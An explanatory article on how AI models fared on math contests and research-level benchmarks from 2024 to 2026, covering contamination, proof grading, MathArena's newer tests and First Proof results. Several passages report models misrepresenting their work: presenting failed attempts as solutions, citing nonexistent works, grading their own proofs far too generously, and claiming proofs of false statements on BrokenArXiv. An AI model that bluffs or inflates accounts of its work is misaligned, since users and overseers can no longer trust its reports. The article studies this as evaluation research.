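Models released before September 2024, the month OpenAI previewed o1, all scored below 10%. xAI's Grok 4, which came out 14 months after GPT-4o, got 111 of 120 answers right (92.5%). Good scores also became much cheaper. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 90.0% for about $0.21 per contest, roughly a ninth of what o3-mini cost at high effort.

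The later scores are weaker evidence of ability because HMMT's solutions were online by the time these models came out. Training on those solutions may have raised the scores, as contamination probably did on AIME 2024. OpenAI also ran its own tests, at the highest reasoning effort available. It can't have followed MathArena's procedure exactly, because its scores of 96.3% and 99.4% are impossible with 120 answers.

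None of this shows that any developer trained on the problems. Testing the models on new problems is a better way to find out whether the gains were real.

### The 2026 contest

MathArena took 33 problems from the February 2026 HMMT, leaving out those that needed a proof or a construction. The individual rounds had 30 problems in 2025, so if the format stayed the same, at least three of the 33 came from another round. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from May 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 97%, or 128 correct answers out of 132, with four attempts at each problem.

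A model that had only memorised the 2025 solutions could not have done this, so the near-perfect scores on the 2025 problems are believable, even if contamination helped a little. But GPT-5.5's result could be contaminated too, because OpenAI published the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, in April 2026, two months after the 2026 contest. That is a short time to add new data to a model, though it is possible. The paper gives no separate HMMT 2026 scores for models released before the contest.

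The cleanest evidence comes from the December 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The organisers gave the MathArena researchers the problems at the time of the contest, and the researchers ran models that were already available. The official graders marked the solutions, knowing AI systems had written them. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2, running inside software that made it check and revise its work, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

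The Putnam also requires proofs, so this score answers a second doubt about the HMMT results, namely whether the models could justify their answers.

### Right answers without sound reasoning

Since HMMT's individual rounds don't grade reasoning, a model could get full credit for the snake problem by spotting the formula in small cases without proving it.

In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether models could write complete proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*). They used the six problems of that year's USAMO, starting within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times, with instructions to include all steps and a warning that human judges would grade the result.

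The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each problem independently, out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress. They practised on three problems from the year before. They marked the first models' solutions without knowing which model had written each one, but the marking was not fully anonymous for models added later, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini.

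| Model | HMMT February 2025 | USAMO 2025, out of 42 points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 76.7% | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5% | 10.3 |
| o3 (high) | 77.5% | 9.1 |
| o4-mini (high) | 82.5% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 41.7% | 2.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5% | 0.9 |

Balunovic and colleagues report slightly different averages for some models, such as 10.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put the median score of students at the USAMO at 15, though all of those students had already done very well on AIME.

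o3-mini had the best HMMT score of any model released before that contest, but it came last of the eleven models on the USAMO. Its exact place means little, because the test could not separate the bottom models from one another. Seven of the eleven scored 2.0 or less. Between them they produced 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3, earned all seven points.

Part of the fall is due to difficulty, since the USAMO is a harder contest than HMMT. The fifth problem shows that the need for a proof also mattered. It takes the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle, raises each to the power k, adds them up and divides by n + 1. The task is to find every k for which the result is always an integer. The row for n = 2 is 1, 2, 1, which gives

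(1 + 2ᵏ + 1) ÷ 3 = (2 + 2ᵏ) ÷ 3.

This is an integer only when k is even, so one line of arithmetic rules out every odd k. For k = 2, the next few rows give 5, 14 and 42, which suggests that even values work, and the answer is all even k. A solver could stop there and get full credit on a test like HMMT. The USAMO also requires a proof that every even k works for every n, which is most of the work, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

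The judges often saw models check a pattern in small cases and then assert that it always holds. o3-mini also tended to call an essential step "trivial" and skip it. On the fifth problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify but gave only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

The models also almost always presented their failed attempts as solutions, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. On the sixth problem, all four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts cited works that the judges could not find.

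These results are consistent with the HMMT scores. A user could expect o3-mini to find the correct number on about two-thirds of HMMT-style problems, but almost never to write a correct proof for an olympiad problem.

### Proofs a year later

By the March 2026 USAMO, this weakness had largely disappeared. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, equivalent to losing three of 168 points over four attempts. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released the same month as the contest, scored 95.2%.

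GPT-5.5 came out after the 2026 USAMO, when solutions were already online. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 74.4%, is a safer comparison because its model card dates from February 2026, the month before the contest. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best score from a model released before the 2025 contest at just below 5%. That figure excludes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Petrov and colleagues count as released before the contest. If they are right, the starting point was about 25%, and the score still tripled in a year.

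The grading also changed. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues found that language models were poor judges of proofs. When o3-mini marked its own solutions, it gave them 19.5 points out of 42, compared with 0.9 from the human judges. For 2026, three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked each proof against a detailed scheme. If their marks were close, the lowest counted. Otherwise, each model saw the others' assessments and marked the proof again.

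The MathArena team then reviewed every solution by hand and rarely changed the jury's mark. For GPT-5.4's own proofs, the jury and the human reviewers both gave 95.2%. The review was less thorough for the two geometry problems, where many models had written pages of algebra. The reviewers assumed that the jury had found every error in those proofs and mainly checked that it had marked the errors consistently. If all three judges missed an error there, the scores are slightly too high, but this could not explain a rise from 25% to 98%.

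### Why MathArena moved on

Balunovic and colleagues predicted in 2025 that final-answer contests might be saturated as early as 2026, meaning the best models would score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. This prediction proved correct, with GPT-5.5 scoring 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. Of the tests in the original paper, MathArena now maintains only Project Euler, which gains a new problem every week. The researchers still find final-answer contests useful for evaluating smaller models and for testing whether a new training method works.

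MathArena's researchers first tried to keep the format and make the problems harder. In August 2025 they built Apex from 2025 contest problems that four leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, had each failed on all four attempts. This method also tends to select faulty problems, since no model can find the right answer to a problem that is wrong or ambiguous. Closer checking at a late stage cut the set from 24 problems to 12. By May 2026 the best model scored 80% on those 12.

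Other new tests draw on recent research papers from arXiv, a server where mathematicians post their work before publication. Each measures something that HMMT could not:

- ArXivMath asks for the final answer to a research question, such as a formula or a bound. GPT-5.5 scored 74%.
- BrokenArXiv takes a true result, changes it into a plausible but false statement, and tells the model to try to prove it. A model gets full credit for pointing out that the statement is false or for admitting that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, GPT-5.4 scored 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5%.
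- ArXivLean asks for a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-5.5 scored 17%.

The BrokenArXiv results suggest that models kept bluffing even after they became able to write proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% on the USAMO but almost always claimed to prove BrokenArXiv's false statements. Because asking a model to "try to prove" something pushes it towards a proof, the researchers also ran a version that let models decide whether each statement was true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 81% of the true statements correctly but only 61% of the false ones.

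The Lean score, by contrast, is low because some of the proofs rely on mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean, so they could take thousands of lines of code.

MathArena also needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

p = σ(α(θ − d)),

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance. The average of p over all the questions gives an overall score, which can rest partly on tests the model never took. The best overall score rose from 45% in May 2025, for o4-mini, to 84% a year later, for GPT-5.5.

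### Research problems in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had not. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten long-open problems, which OpenAI said cost about $2,000. But a list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model fails, because the company chooses which results to announce.

First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, measures failures too. It chooses ten research problems before any model sees them. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that mathematicians have already solved each problem, with a proof of at most 12 pages, but have not made the solution public. This protects against memorised answers in the same way as a new contest. Nature described the previous round, whose results came out in June 2026, as the first test to combine research-level questions,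 unseen problems and formal grading by mathematicians.

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system in that June round got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. In October 2026, First Proof gave five systems 24 hours each on ten new problems, without human help. Thirty experts marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A wrong answer could lose points, so submitting nothing was better than submitting an uncertain answer.

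OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls language models many times to break up a problem and check the work), solved nine for $1,888. It used Astra along with models from Anthropic and Google, and its team includes Jasper Dekoninck of MathArena. Each problem was solved by at least one of the five systems.

Astra and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than their counterparts had in June, but the problems were different, and a difference of two out of ten could easily be due to chance. ProofCouncil's lead over Astra could also be due to chance.

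The reviewers were less impressed by the writing. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition. HMMT's final-answer format could not have revealed either problem.

Open-weight models did much worse on First Proof's problems than their contest scores would suggest. GPT-OSS-120B had come within a few points of the best models on HMMT February 2025. The First Proof entry built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a harness that cost about $2,000 to run, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. The reviewers considered it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which had scored 100% on HMMT ten months earlier. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027 to find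 out how the open-weight ones fail.
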